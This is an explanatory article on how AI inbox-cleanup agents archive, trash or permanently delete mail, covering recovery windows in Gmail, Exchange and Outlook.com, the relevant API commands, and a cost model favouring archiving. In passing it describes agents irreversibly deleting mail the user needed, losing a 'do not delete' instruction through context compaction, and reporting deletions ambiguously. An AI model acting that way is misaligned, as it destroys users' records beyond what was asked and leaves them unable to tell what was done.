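# Deleting or archiving mail: the defaults of AI assistants that clean up inboxes

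## What happens to a message when an agent archives, trashes or deletes it?

An AI email assistant is a language model that can read, sort, file and discard the messages in somebody's mailbox. It is a kind of *agent*, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. Each tool is a small program that does one thing, such as listing or moving mail. The user states a goal in ordinary words and the agent works out the steps.

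An agent asked to clean up an inbox can do one of three things with each message it removes. It can *archive* the message, which takes it out of the inbox but keeps it indefinitely. It can *trash* it, which moves it to Gmail's Trash or Outlook's Deleted Items, where the user can still get it back. Or it can *permanently delete* it, after which the user cannot restore it with the mailbox's ordinary tools. The inbox looks the same in all three cases. Hardly anyone would miss an old newsletter, but an inbox of 6,000 messages probably also contains receipts, contracts and letters.

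### Where the message goes

Archiving, trashing and deleting all remove a message from the inbox, but they differ in where the message goes, whether an ordinary search finds it, whether it still takes up storage, and whether it will be permanently deleted after a set time.

| | Where it sits | Ordinary search | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Archive** | Gmail: All Mail. Outlook: Archive folder | Finds it | Still counts | None, unless an employer sets one |
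| **Trash** | Gmail: Trash. Outlook: Deleted Items | Gmail: leaves it out. Outlook: depends on a setting | Still counts | Gmail and Outlook.com: 30 days. Work accounts: up to the administrator |
| **Permanent deletion** | Out of the user's reach | Does not find it | Stops counting | Already run out |

The time limit on recovering deleted mail matters most when an agent deletes a message by mistake and nobody notices. Gmail permanently removes a message after 30 days in Trash, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Outlook.com, Microsoft's personal mail service, also empties Deleted Items after 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Storage limits in Outlook.com*. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, used to have a 30-day limit but now keeps deleted items indefinitely or for as long as the administrator chooses. Archived mail has no such limit by default,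 but an employer can set one, since the retention policies in Microsoft's *Learn about retention for Exchange* can cover every folder in a mailbox.

Trashing a message doesn't free storage right away. Messages in Gmail's Trash and Spam count against the account's limit until the user permanently deletes them, according to Google's *Manage your storage in Drive, Gmail & Photos*, and the total can take another 48 to 72 hours to update. Archived mail counts too, because the limit covers all Gmail messages and attachments. An account that reaches the limit can no longer send or receive mail, and incoming messages bounce back to their senders. If the user's account is full, archiving 6,000 messages won't free any space, and trashing them won't either until somebody empties the trash or the 30 days run out.

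"Delete" has different meanings across mail systems, so an agent that reports "I deleted 300 emails" hasn't made clear whether the user can recover them. Gmail's "Delete" button moves a message to the trash, while "Delete forever" removes it permanently. In Outlook, Microsoft tells personal users that pressing Shift and Delete together removes a message permanently. On Exchange, Microsoft describes the same keystroke as a "soft delete", which skips Deleted Items and puts the message in a hidden folder named Recoverable Items, where it can stay for a while longer.

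### Gmail labels and Outlook folders

Archiving also means different things at the two providers, because they organise mail differently. Gmail keeps only one copy of each email and can attach several labels to it. A message appears in the inbox because it has the system label INBOX, and Trash is a system label too. Archiving the garden centre newsletter removes INBOX, and the message stays in All Mail with any other labels the user had given it. OpenWork Labs' *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*, the vendor documentation for an agent mail tool, likewise says that archiving removes INBOX and unarchiving adds it back.

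This makes archiving in Gmail easy to reverse. According to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*, a user can find archived mail in All Mail or by searching for "in:archive", and an archived message returns to the inbox when somebody replies to it. If the agent archives an ongoing conversation by mistake, the next reply therefore brings it back.

Archiving a message in Outlook moves it from one folder to another. In classic Outlook, the older Windows program, Backspace sends the selected message to the Archive folder, and Delete sends it to Deleted Items. The Archive button works on messages in any folder, so a receipt that the user had filed under "Tax 2024" leaves that folder when an agent archives it. Putting it back requires knowing which folder it came from. In Gmail, archiving removes the INBOX label and leaves the "Tax 2024" label in place.

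Microsoft also uses the word "archive" for two other things. The first is a separate mailbox for old mail that organisations can give their staff, called the Online Archive in classic Outlook and the In-Place Archive in new Outlook. An administrator has to switch it on and sets the policies that move mail into it. Microsoft's *Manage email storage with In-Place/Online Archive mailboxes* warns users not to confuse it with the ordinary Archive folder, which is where the "Move to Archive" button puts mail. The second is AutoArchive, an older feature that moves mail off the server into a file on the user's own computer. Microsoft notes that those messages are lost if the hard drive fails.

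In March 2026, a user whose Outlook mailbox was 93% full asked on Microsoft's support forum for help moving lots of inbox mail to the archive (Feng, 2026). A moderator replied that the Archive button would tidy the mailbox but not shrink it, because the Archive folder is part of the same mailbox. To free space, the user would have to move mail to the Online Archive or to a file on the computer. An agent with only the Archive button could have moved every message and left the mailbox 93% full.

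### What search finds

People rarely browse an archive; they search for a message when they need it. Archived mail therefore remains easy to use as long as search can find it. If search skips the trash, people can easily forget a trashed message until it is automatically deleted.

A standard Gmail search leaves out Spam and Trash by default, according to Google's *Search in Gmail*, and users have to open the advanced options and choose "Mail & Spam & Trash" to include them. Google's *Find 'missing' emails more easily in Gmail* (2015) announced that Gmail would check both folders anyway and show a note at the foot of the results when something there matched. But that announcement is more than ten years old, and the current help page sends people to the advanced options, so it would be unwise to count on the note.

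Whether an Outlook search finds an archived or deleted message depends on the version and the settings. Classic Outlook searches the whole mailbox by default, including the Archive folder, according to Microsoft. The search options have a separate checkbox for Deleted Items. Microsoft tells people to tick it when results are missing, which implies that it is off by default, and Office Watch, an independent news site about Microsoft Office, wrote in 2016 that these searches usually exclude the folder. New Outlook has a similar setting, "Include deleted items". Microsoft tells users to make sure it is on but doesn't give its default, so it is safest to assume that a search may miss a trashed message.

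Microsoft warns that broad searches in classic Outlook return few or no results from the separate archive mailbox, but says that new Outlook searches it automatically. The ordinary Archive folder doesn't have this problem, and the University of Rochester gives its staff and students this reason for using it.

### How an agent works through an inbox

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools, and the user's permission to use them, to act on a mailbox. The user grants that permission when signing in by approving a *permission scope*, the set of mailbox actions the application may take. Gmail has several scopes. One lets an application only view messages. Another, gmail.modify, lets it read, write and send mail but not immediately and permanently delete it. Only the broadest scope lets an application permanently delete mail without going through the trash, and Google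 tells developers to request it only if they need that ability.

Archiving a message requires the gmail.modify scope, as OpenWork Labs specify for their tool. The same scope lets an agent move messages to the trash, and no scope on Google's list allows archiving but not trashing. A careful choice of scope can therefore prevent the agent from permanently deleting messages itself, but the model still decides whether to archive or trash them. Trashed messages can still be lost, because Gmail deletes them after 30 days unless the user restores them.

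The agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. In the example, the model might start by requesting 25 messages that have the INBOX label and are more than two years old. According to Google's *List Gmail messages*, Gmail lists the newest first and returns only an ID for each message and one for its thread. The tool has to make a separate request for each message to get its sender or contents, so looking at 25 messages takes 26 requests.

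The model then classifies the 25 messages. Suppose it finds 19 newsletters, four receipts and two letters from a landlord. It decides that the newsletters can go and calls a tool on them. Which tool it calls determines whether the garden centre newsletter ends up in All Mail or in Trash. The software carries out the call, and the loop moves on to the next 25 messages. At that rate the whole inbox takes 240 rounds, and the user has no part in any of them unless the developer has built in a pause.

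If the agent checks its work by listing the mailbox again, it may not see the messages it trashed, because a Gmail listing includes Spam and Trash only if the tool turns that option on. A user who runs an ordinary search may miss them too.

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its *context window*. This has to hold the user's request, the tool descriptions, the messages the agent has read and the record of what it has done, so a cleanup of thousands of messages can easily fill it. Many agents deal with this by *context compaction*, which replaces the long session history with a short summary. The summary can leave out details, including an instruction not to delete anything, and the model then no longer has them in its context window.

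### Why "clean up" leaves the choice open

The user in the example asked for a clean inbox. An empty inbox satisfies that request, and an agent can empty it by archiving or deleting the mail. The wording doesn't show which the user meant, and the way mail providers use such words doesn't help much. Under the heading "How to clean up your Mailbox", Microsoft points users to a storage page where they can permanently delete everything in a folder. Google also uses "cleanup" to mean freeing space, by finding large files and old attachments. But Microsoft also recommends the Archive button for keeping an inbox clear of mail the user has already dealt with. The training data of a model that learned from text like this would contain many examples of both meanings.

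An agent that doesn't know whether the user wants more space or a clearer inbox can ask or guess. If it archives mail when the user wanted space, the account stays full and the user loses only time. If it trashes mail when the user wanted a clearer inbox, the user may not notice the loss until a search for an old contract finds nothing, quite possibly after the 30 days are over.

Developers can try to reduce how much the agent has to guess in the tool itself. OpenWork Labs tells agents in its documentation to change mail "only when explicitly requested by the user", and adds that having the tool available does not count as authorization. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to "clean up my inbox", because the user has clearly asked for some change but has not explicitly asked for any particular one.

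## How long can a deleted message be recovered in Gmail and Outlook?

A user has a limited time to recover mail that an agent wrongly discarded. This *recovery window* lasts 30 days in a personal Gmail account and up to 60 days in a personal Outlook.com account. In a work account, it depends on the administrator's settings. The window also depends on which command the agent used, because some commands skip the trash and leave a shorter window or none.

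### Gmail

Gmail keeps a message in Trash for 30 days from the day somebody trashes it. During that time, the user can move it back to the inbox or to another label. The "Delete forever" button removes selected messages from Trash sooner, and "Empty Trash now" removes all of them. Google says users can't recover a message after that.

The owner of a personal account can also try Google's *Gmail Message Recovery Tool*, which is for people whose mail may have disappeared "due to someone accessing your account without permission". A mistaken cleanup doesn't really fit that description, since the user gave the agent permission when signing in. The tool's opening page gives no time limit or guarantee of recovery, so it would be unwise to count on it.

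In Google Workspace, Google's paid suite for employers and schools, an administrator can restore a message for 25 days after Gmail has permanently deleted it, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. A message that stays in Trash for the full 30 days can therefore be recovered for 55 days in total. If the agent empties the trash on the first day, the message can be recovered for only 25 days, and only by the administrator.

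The administrator chooses a user, a date range and a type of data, and the tool restores the mail that Gmail permanently deleted in that range. It can't pick out single messages, so if an agent deleted 3,999 newsletters and one contract, restoring the contract probably means restoring the newsletters too. The restored mail can take several days to appear, and nobody can stop or pause the process once it has started. Drafts, messages from the spam folder and deleted labels don't come back. The tool also doesn't restore messages that are still in Trash, so the user has to move those out by hand.

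Some organisations also pay for Google Vault, which keeps mail for legal and compliance purposes. If a retention rule or a legal hold covered the lost messages, a Vault user can still find and export them after the 25 days. Google says Vault can't restore them directly to the owner's Gmail account, so the owner gets an exported copy.

### Exchange Online

Work and school accounts in Outlook usually run on Exchange Online, where a deleted message can pass through several folders before it disappears. Pressing Delete moves it to Deleted Items, where it stays for as long as the administrator allows.

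A message leaves Deleted Items when the user deletes it from there, somebody empties the folder, or an automatic policy clears it out. When the user removes it, Microsoft calls this a *soft delete*, the same term it uses for Shift+Delete. The message goes to Deletions, a subfolder of Recoverable Items. Outlook doesn't show Recoverable Items in the folder list, but the user can reach Deletions through the command "Recover items deleted from this folder", or "Recover Deleted Items From Server" in classic Outlook.

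Exchange keeps messages in the Deletions folder for 14 days by default, then removes them. An administrator can extend this to at most 30 days. Calendar items stay for 120 days by default.

A *hard delete* marks a message for removal from the mailbox database, for example when a user purges it from the recovery window in Outlook. If the organisation uses single item recovery, the message then goes to another subfolder, Purges, which the user cannot open. An administrator can still find it there with eDiscovery, Microsoft's search tool for legal investigations, until the same 14 to 30 days are up. Microsoft describes no similar way to recover the message without single item recovery or a hold.

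A legal hold suspends these time limits. Organisations use one to preserve a mailbox for a court case or an investigation, and Exchange stops clearing out Deletions and Purges until somebody lifts it. An administrator who hears about a bad cleanup in time could therefore place a hold first and sort out the messages afterwards. Google similarly recommends that Workspace administrators have a Vault user put the mailbox on hold before they start a restore.

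A very large cleanup can shorten the window. Recoverable Items has its own storage limits, by default a warning level of 20 GB and a maximum of 30 GB. At the warning level, Exchange starts removing the messages that entered the folder first, even if their 14 days aren't over. Ordinary newsletters are too small for this to matter much, but 4,000 messages with an average of 5 MB of attachments come to 20 GB, and an agent asked to free up space would look for such messages. At 30 GB, the user can't delete anything more. For mailboxes on hold, Microsoft raises these limits to 90 and 100 GB.

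Because Recoverable Items has a separate limit, messages there no longer count against the main mailbox. An Exchange user who needs space can empty Deleted Items, gain the space at once and still have two weeks to recover the messages. A Gmail user can gain the space only by giving up the chance to recover them.

Organisations set different recovery periods. UT Austin keeps deleted mail for staff and students for 30 days in Deleted Items and then 14 days in Recoverable Items, 44 days in total, according to *Recover Deleted Email*. It keeps no backups of individual mailboxes, so the mail can't be recovered after that. Metropolitan Community College's *Recover an Email Item No Longer in Your Deleted Items Folder* says users can recover mail for up to 30 days after they empty Deleted Items, the longest period Exchange permits. Users have to ask their employer or school which periods apply, because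 two Exchange mailboxes that look identical in Outlook can have different ones.

### Outlook.com

Personal Outlook.com accounts have fixed recovery periods. A deleted message stays in Deleted Items for 30 days, and the user can recover it for another 30 days after that. The total of 60 days is twice as long as in a personal Gmail account.

Outlook on the web has a setting that empties Deleted Items every time the user signs out, which can cut the recovery time in half. A message that an agent deletes in the morning may then move to Recoverable Items the same evening, leaving the user 30 days to recover it. The user can switch this setting off under "Message handling", and it makes sense to check it before giving an agent access to the mailbox.

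Personal users have no administrator to ask for help once the recovery period ends. In March 2026, a man who had lost mail in a security incident asked for help in the Microsoft Q&A thread *how to recover deleted emails*. A moderator replied that Microsoft cannot restore Outlook.com messages once they are no longer in the folders, Deleted Items or recoverable storage.

The version of Outlook also affects how much work a recovery takes:

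- Outlook on the web returns recovered messages to their original folders where it can. If the folder no longer exists, they go to the inbox.
- Classic Outlook puts them in Deleted Items, and the user has to move them again. Anyone who forgets this leaves the messages in the folder they had just disappeared from.
- A mobile browser can't open Recoverable Items at all, and UT Austin warns that Outlook for Mac can't either.

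Deleted folders are harder to recover than deleted messages. If a user presses Shift+Delete on a folder in an Exchange mailbox, Exchange permanently deletes the folder but moves the messages inside it to Deletions. The user can recover the messages but not the folder, so someone who had sorted ten years of receipts into folders by tax year would have to sort them again.

### Which command did the agent use?

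The periods above apply to messages that go to the trash first. The ordinary Delete button sends them there, but an agent normally works through an *API*, a set of commands that a service offers to other software, and the API may have several commands for deleting. Which of these an assistant can use varies by product.

#### Gmail

Gmail's API has one command for trashing a message, messages.trash, and another for permanently deleting it, messages.delete. A trashed message can be recovered for the usual 30 days. Google's *Method*, the reference entry for messages.delete, warns that deletion is immediate and cannot be undone, and recommends messages.trash instead. When messages.delete succeeds, it returns an empty reply, so the agent receives no copy of the deleted message.

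Because messages.delete works only with the full mail scope, a tool that has just gmail.modify can trash messages but cannot use this command.

It isn't clear whether a Workspace administrator can restore messages that an agent removed with messages.delete. Google's instructions for administrators cover mail "permanently deleted within the past 25 days", which could include these messages. But the instructions describe mail that has passed through Trash and don't mention the API, and according to the API reference, the operation cannot be undone. Developers shouldn't rely on an administrator being able to recover the messages, though an administrator should still try.

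A related command, batchDelete, permanently deletes up to 1,000 messages per request and also requires the full mail scope. Deleting 4,000 messages takes four requests with batchDelete and 4,000 with messages.delete, so a user who sees the inbox shrinking has a better chance of stopping messages.delete partway.

#### Microsoft Graph

Software usually accesses Outlook mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's online services. Graph offers several ways to remove a message from the inbox, and its delete command doesn't do the same thing as Outlook's Delete button.

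To put a message in Deleted Items, a developer has to use the move command and name that folder as the destination. Microsoft's *message* gives this example in its description of the command. A message moved this way can be recovered for as long as one the user deletes in Outlook.

Graph's ordinary delete command skips Deleted Items. Practical 365's *Use the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK to Find and Remove Mailbox Items*, a guide for administrators, explains that the PowerShell version of the command sends messages to the Deletions folder in Recoverable Items, and recommends the move command for readers who want them in Deleted Items instead. Two of Microsoft's reference pages could easily lead a developer to think that the delete command moves messages to Deleted Items. *message delete*, the page for the command, doesn't mention where the message goes, and *mailFolder resource type* describes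 Deleted Items as the folder that items move to when somebody deletes them.

Other accounts support this. Lukas Matyska, who writes for a company that sells software for working with Graph, also calls the ordinary delete command a soft delete in *Migrating from EWS to Microsoft Graph*. In a 2022 Microsoft Q&A thread, *delete email by java code using Graph API*, a programmer complained that messages deleted through Graph went to the recoverable items instead of Deleted Items, and nobody explained why.

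At UT Austin, a message can be recovered for 44 days if it goes through Deleted Items, but for only 14 if it goes straight to Deletions. In the second case, a user who hears that the agent "deleted" the message will probably open Deleted Items, find nothing there and assume that it is gone for good.

Graph's third command, permanentDelete, immediately puts the message beyond the user's reach. Microsoft announced it in April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) as one of a set of commands to replace those in Exchange Web Services, an older API that it planned to retire in October 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) gives the example of clearing out an old mailbox after an organisation has moved somebody's mail elsewhere.

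Office 365 for IT Pros tried Microsoft Graph's permanent-delete command on an old message. The command didn't ask for confirmation or report whether the deletion had worked. The message went to the Purges folder, where Outlook's recovery command can't reach it and the usual administrator command for listing recoverable items doesn't find it. Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserMessagePermanent*, which documents a PowerShell version, confirms that deleted messages go there. That version asks for confirmation only if the person running it turns that option on.

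How long the message stays in Purges is less certain. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Exchange removes it the next time its automatic cleanup process visits the mailbox, unless the mailbox is on hold. Microsoft says only that removal happens "after a set period of time". Its description of single item recovery suggests that, where an organisation uses that feature, the message stays until the normal 14 to 30 days are over, and an administrator can find it with eDiscovery during that time. The test doesn't show which account is right, because the mailbox also had 2,543 items in a subfolder that Exchange uses for mail under a hold or retention policy. An administrator who wants the message back should assume there is little time.

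Unlike Gmail, Graph also requires the same permission, Mail.ReadWrite, for both the ordinary delete command and permanentDelete, in work and personal accounts. An agent that has this permission so that it can file newsletters is therefore also allowed to delete them permanently. Whether it can do so depends on the tools the developer has given it.

Developers who build on another company's connector should test its delete action by deleting an unimportant message and trying to restore it. The delete action in Azure Logic Apps, a Microsoft service for automating office tasks, also skips Deleted Items, according to a 2023 answer in Microsoft Q&A's *Email deletion using Logic App*. The answer names Purges as the destination, whereas Practical 365 named Deletions for Graph. If the answer is right, users cannot recover a message deleted this way.

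#### IMAP

An agent can also delete mail over IMAP, an older standard that works with most mail services. This takes two steps. The agent first flags the message as "deleted". The message stays in its folder, and the agent can still clear the flag. An *expunge* command then removes the flagged messages from that folder.

IMAP doesn't automatically move deleted messages to a trash folder. To keep a message recoverable, a program has to move it to the trash instead of flagging it as deleted and expunging it. The effect of an expunge depends on the mail service. In Gmail, users can choose whether a message that a program expunges from its last visible folder is archived, moved to Trash or permanently deleted. Depending on that setting, the same agent could archive one person's mail and permanently delete another's.

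Microsoft says that if the folder list in classic Outlook shows "Trash" instead of "Deleted Items," the account doesn't support recovering messages after they leave that folder.

### An example: deleted on 1 March, noticed on 5 April

Suppose on 1 March an agent removes 4,000 of the 6,000 messages in an inbox, including a letter from the landlord. The owner looks for the letter on 5 April, 35 days later. The table shows the result for each kind of account, assuming that Exchange uses its default of 14 days in Recoverable Items and nobody has placed a hold on the mailbox.

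| Account | The agent only trashed the mail | The agent also emptied the trash on 1 March | The agent used a permanent-delete command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal Gmail** | Lost on 31 March | Lost on 1 March | Lost on 1 March |
| **Gmail in Workspace** | Administrator can restore it until 25 April | Administrator's window closed on 26 March | Cannot be undone, according to Google |
| **Exchange, no automatic emptying** | Still in Deleted Items | Lost on 15 March | User lost it on 1 March, administrator by 15 March |
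| **Exchange, emptied after 30 days** | User can restore it until 14 April | Lost on 15 March | User lost it on 1 March, administrator by 15 March |
| **Outlook.com** | User can restore it until 30 April | Lost on 31 March | Lost on 1 March |

If the agent only trashed the mail, the owner can get the letter back everywhere except in a personal Gmail account, where the recovery period ended five days ago. In Exchange without automatic emptying, the owner can open Deleted Items and move the letter back. With automatic emptying, the letter moved from Deleted Items to Recoverable Items on 31 March and will stay there for nine more days.

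The owner needs to search by the right date, though. The "Deleted On" column in classic Outlook's recovery dialog shows when a message left Deleted Items, so the agent's 4,000 messages would appear under 31 March, not 1 March. A Workspace administrator also has to choose a range that includes 31 March, when Gmail permanently deleted the mail, because the restore tool accepts only dates from the last 25 days.

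If the agent also emptied the trash, the letter is lost in every row of the table. A longer retention period set by the Exchange administrator wouldn't have helped, because even the maximum of 30 days would have ended on 31 March. Graph's ordinary delete command has the same result in Exchange, since it also puts the messages in Deletions on 1 March. The owner's recovery period could therefore run out even if the agent never touched Deleted Items.

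If the owner had noticed on 10 March, the mail could still have been recovered in Exchange, Outlook.com and Workspace, even after the agent had emptied the trash, but not in a personal Gmail account. After a permanent-delete command, noticing early helps only an organisation whose administrator can still find the messages, or that had already placed the mailbox under a hold or retention rule.

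## Is archiving the better default?

When a user asks for a cleanup without saying what should happen to the mail, archiving is usually the better default. Keeping an old message does very little harm, while a trashed one may be needed after the recovery window has closed. There are also good arguments for deletion, including full accounts and data-protection law, and it is the better choice for some mail.

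### Comparing the expected costs

Nobody can tell in advance exactly which old messages their owner will want again. The choice is therefore between a small cost for every message kept and a larger loss for the few that somebody later needs and can't get back. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the owner will later want the message.
- *L* is the loss if the message is gone by then, counted in money.
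- *r* is the chance that somebody notices the mistake and undoes it in time.
- *k* is the cost of keeping the message. It includes storage, clutter in search results and the risk that an intruder reads the message.

Archiving costs *k* per message. Trashing costs nothing unless the owner wants the message and nobody has restored it, so its expected cost is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Trashing is cheaper only when

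*p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent trashes 5,000 messages and there is a 0.2% chance that the owner will want any one of them. On average, the owner will want ten. If the owner notices and undoes 30% of the mistakes in time, three messages are recovered and seven are lost. At $50 per lost message, the expected loss is $350, or 7 cents per message trashed. Trashing them makes sense only if keeping a message costs more than 7 cents.

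Storage alone costs far less than $350. At 75 KB each, the 5,000 messages take up 375 MB, or 2.5% of the 15 GB that Google gives a personal account for free. If extra storage costs $2 a month for 100 GB, keeping them all costs about 9 cents a year, and the total would take almost 3,900 years to reach $350.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If *p* were ten times smaller and a lost message cost only $10, the break-even cost would fall to 0.14 cents, still about eight times the price of storing one message for ten years. Trashing is justified only if the other parts of *k* are large or the mail is nearly worthless.

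### Newsletters, contracts and unread letters

Some mail is nearly worthless, and the average of 0.2% hides this. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 messages are newsletters and promotions, and the owner will want one of them again. The other 500 come from people, banks and shops, and the owner will want nine. The total is still ten, but the break-even costs are very different:

| | Messages | Wanted later | *p* | Break-even *k* |
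|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newsletters and promotions** | 4,500 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.8 cents |
| **Everything else** | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 63 cents |
| **All mail** | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 7 cents |

The break-even figure for newsletters is probably still too high, because it assumes that losing one costs $50. If losing one costs $2, it drops to 0.03 cents, and even a little clutter could make trashing the better choice. An agent that could reliably recognise newsletters would have a good case for trashing them.

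If the assistant wrongly counts five bank letters or contracts among the 4,500 newsletters, those five add $3.15 to the expected loss, while the newsletters themselves account for only $1.40. The sender's address isn't enough to tell important mail from newsletters, since a shop may send receipts and sale announcements from the same address, as an airline may with tickets and special offers.

Losses also vary too widely for a single value of *L* to represent them well. Most lost messages take a few minutes to replace, because the sender can send them again. Losing a few could cost thousands of dollars, for example if a message is the only written record of a landlord's promise to return a deposit or pay for repairs. Suppose one trashed message in 10,000 is worth $20,000 to its owner. With *r* still at 0.3, those messages alone add $1.40 to the expected cost of trashing each message, twenty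 times the original break-even. Nobody has measured how common such messages are, so the 7 cents illustrates a way of thinking about the problem and is not an estimate.

The chance of recovery also varies. Someone who remembers a message may search for it, fail to find it and look in the trash. But if the agent trashes an email about a rent increase before the owner has seen it, the owner has no reason to look for it, and *r* for that email is close to zero.

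Archiving solves only part of this problem. The owner won't look for the unopened letter in the archive either, but if the landlord phones about it, a search will bring it up. The owner has a fair chance of seeing it before then only if it stays in the inbox. The formula doesn't include that option because it compares only deleting and archiving.

### How people keep and return to old mail

Researchers have studied for thirty years why people let their inboxes fill up. For *Email Overload* (1996), Whittaker and Sidner interviewed 20 office workers at Lotus, a software company, and measured the mailboxes of 18. On average, those 18 workers had 2,482 items in their inboxes and had filed only 858.

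Much of this mail was there for a reason. Some messages contained unfinished tasks, some were long documents that nobody had found time to read, and some belonged to ongoing conversations. Workers kept other messages because they couldn't yet judge their value. One woman who had just started a new job kept mail about servers and infrastructure that she didn't understand, and later used it for a presentation. An agent that read those messages on the day they arrived would have had little evidence that she would need them.

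People also used the inbox to remind themselves of what they still had to do. Five of the workers had tried moving unfinished business to a separate folder, and four of them gave up because they forgot to look there. Archiving an unfinished task has the same drawback. *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) also found, from interviews and the logs of business users, that people commonly put off messages they can't deal with at once. Someone who has left a message in the inbox unanswered for three weeks may still mean to reply.

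Whittaker and Sidner also found that people cleaned up in different ways:

- Six *no filers* didn't use folders and had 3,093 items in their inboxes on average. From time to time they got rid of large numbers of old messages, either by deleting them or by copying them to a separate archive.
- Five *frequent filers* went through the inbox every day, filing or deleting, and kept it at about 43 items.
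- Seven *spring cleaners* tidied up every one to three months. One of them said this was partly to catch things he or she had forgotten to do.

These people could make the same request and need the agent to do different things. An agent that quietly emptied the inbox, whether into the archive or the trash, would badly serve a spring cleaner who used the cleanup to find forgotten tasks.

Whittaker and Sidner's 1996 study was small, and all its participants worked for the company that made their email program. Fisher, Brush and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later*, examined 600 mailboxes at another high-tech company and saw little evidence of distinct strategies for managing email, since most people fell in the middle. Inboxes were about the same size as in 1996, but archives had grown tenfold.

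#### How often people go back

*The Lifetime of Email Messages* (Alrashed, Awadallah and Dumais, 2018) gives the best figures on how often people return to a message. It analysed about 800 million actions by 100,000 people who used Outlook on the web at work between February and May 2017. It counted a revisit each time someone opened a message, moved on to another and then came back to the first.

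People returned to about a third of their messages, usually soon. Half of the returns came within 18 minutes of the previous visit. Of the messages visited more than once, 63% had their last activity within five days of the first. This supports the case for deletion because it suggests that *p* is low for most mail after about a week.

However, a four-month log provides little evidence about old mail. If somebody read a contract in March and needed it again in October, the log would include only the March reading, and the owner would seem to have finished with the message then. The log also covers only work accounts, and people may keep different things at work than they do at home.

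For messages that people in the study visited only once, deletion made up 72% of all actions, and they deleted most such messages without opening them. An agent can't assume that a similar share of an old inbox is safe to discard. If the owner has already deleted the obvious rubbish, the remaining mail is likely to be more valuable than the mail that originally arrived. This doesn't hold for someone who never deletes anything, and an agent could check for that by looking at how the owner has treated earlier messages from the same sender.

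The researchers also asked 395 Microsoft employees about the last time they had gone back to a message. Most (73.4%) were looking for information, such as instructions, a document or the answer to a question, while 20.6% wanted to reply or do something else with the message. In 29% of cases, the message was more than a month old.

That last figure puts a limit on *r*. If an agent had moved every one of those messages to the trash of a personal Gmail account on the day it arrived, 29% would have been gone when the owner came back for them. The true share for all revisits is lower, because respondents tended to recall older messages and forget the many quick returns that appear in the logs. But quick returns are irrelevant to a cleanup of old mail, and the survey has no figure for messages that were already two years old when the agent trashed them.

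Owners aren't very good at predicting their own needs either. When they first read the message, only 62.3% expected to go back to it. To make it easier to find, 27.4% had moved it to a folder and 19.2% had flagged it or marked it as unread, but 38.5% had done nothing. An agent that treats unflagged and unfiled mail as unimportant would therefore discard many messages that people later want. The survey covers only messages that people returned to, so it can't show how many others they expected to need but never did.

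#### Whether clutter makes mail harder to find

Archived mail is useful only if people can find it again, and some of the Lotus workers doubted they could. One was reluctant to archive junk because it made the good material harder to find, and another said of old mail that "it might as well be deleted as buried in this pile of junk".

Search has since made this less of a problem. In the survey by Alrashed and her co-authors, 71.6% of respondents had used search to get back to their message, and 95.5% of all respondents found what they wanted, nearly half of them in less than a minute. The real success rate could be lower, because successful searches may be easier to remember than failed ones and only 13% of the people who received the survey answered it.

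*Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (Whittaker, Matthews and colleagues, 2011) followed 345 people through more than 85,000 attempts to find old messages. Their email program offered search, folders, tags and threading, which groups a message with its replies. People who had built complex folder systems relied on them but were no more successful than others. They also took slightly longer, according to iTnews' *IBM says email filing a waste of time*. Search and threading worked better. An agent can therefore archive mail without sorting it into folders, and the owner will probably still be able to find it.

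One result of that study counts against archiving, though. Participants most often found messages by scrolling, and scrolling through the inbox won't turn up an archived message. People who find their mail this way need to know that the agent has moved it.

Clutter could still be the biggest ordinary drawback of keeping mail. Suppose the 5,000 archived messages add five seconds to every search, and the owner searches 500 times a year. If an hour of the owner's time is worth $30, the delay costs about $21 a year and would take about 17 years to match the $350 of lost mail in the earlier example. *Large-scale analysis of email search and organizational strategies* (Narang, Dumais and Ai, 2017) found that people with larger mailboxes search more, so the number of searches might grow with the archive.

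Five seconds is probably an overestimate of the delay, however. Of the survey respondents who searched, 66.1% used the sender's name or address, and a search for the landlord's name won't bring up the garden centre newsletter. None of these studies compared searches of full and pruned archives, so the size of the delay is a guess.

### Storage and the design of Gmail

The habit of keeping all mail owes a lot to Gmail. When Google (2004) announced the service on 1 April of that year, Google's co-founder Larry Page described a user who had to delete mail "like crazy" to stay under a four-megabyte limit. Gmail came with 1,000 megabytes, 500 times as much as Microsoft's Hotmail, according to McCracken (2014) in *How Gmail Happened*. In the part of the announcement reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service*, Google said people should be able to keep their mail forever. One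 of its slogans was "Don't throw anything away", according to beSpacific's *Google Launches Limited Release of New E-Mail Service*.

Google first designed Gmail to make archiving easier than deleting, and put the delete command in a drop-down menu. BetaNews' *Gmail Gives Up, Adds Delete Button* (2006) reported that the company added a delete button in January 2006 for "those messages you really don't want" but continued to recommend archiving everything else. In *Welcome to the Official Gmail Blog*, Kee (2007) still described Gmail as a service in which nobody should ever have to delete mail.

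This design suited people who had plenty of space. A reviewer for Information Today was already sceptical in 2004, because working with 5 MB presentations and photographs would probably fill the gigabyte in about a year. The reviewer also complained that Gmail couldn't sort mail by size, so the largest messages were hard to find.

The objection still applies to anyone whose account is full, since a single bounced job offer could be a bigger loss than deleting all the old newsletters. *k* is then more than a fraction of a cent, and archiving does not reduce it.

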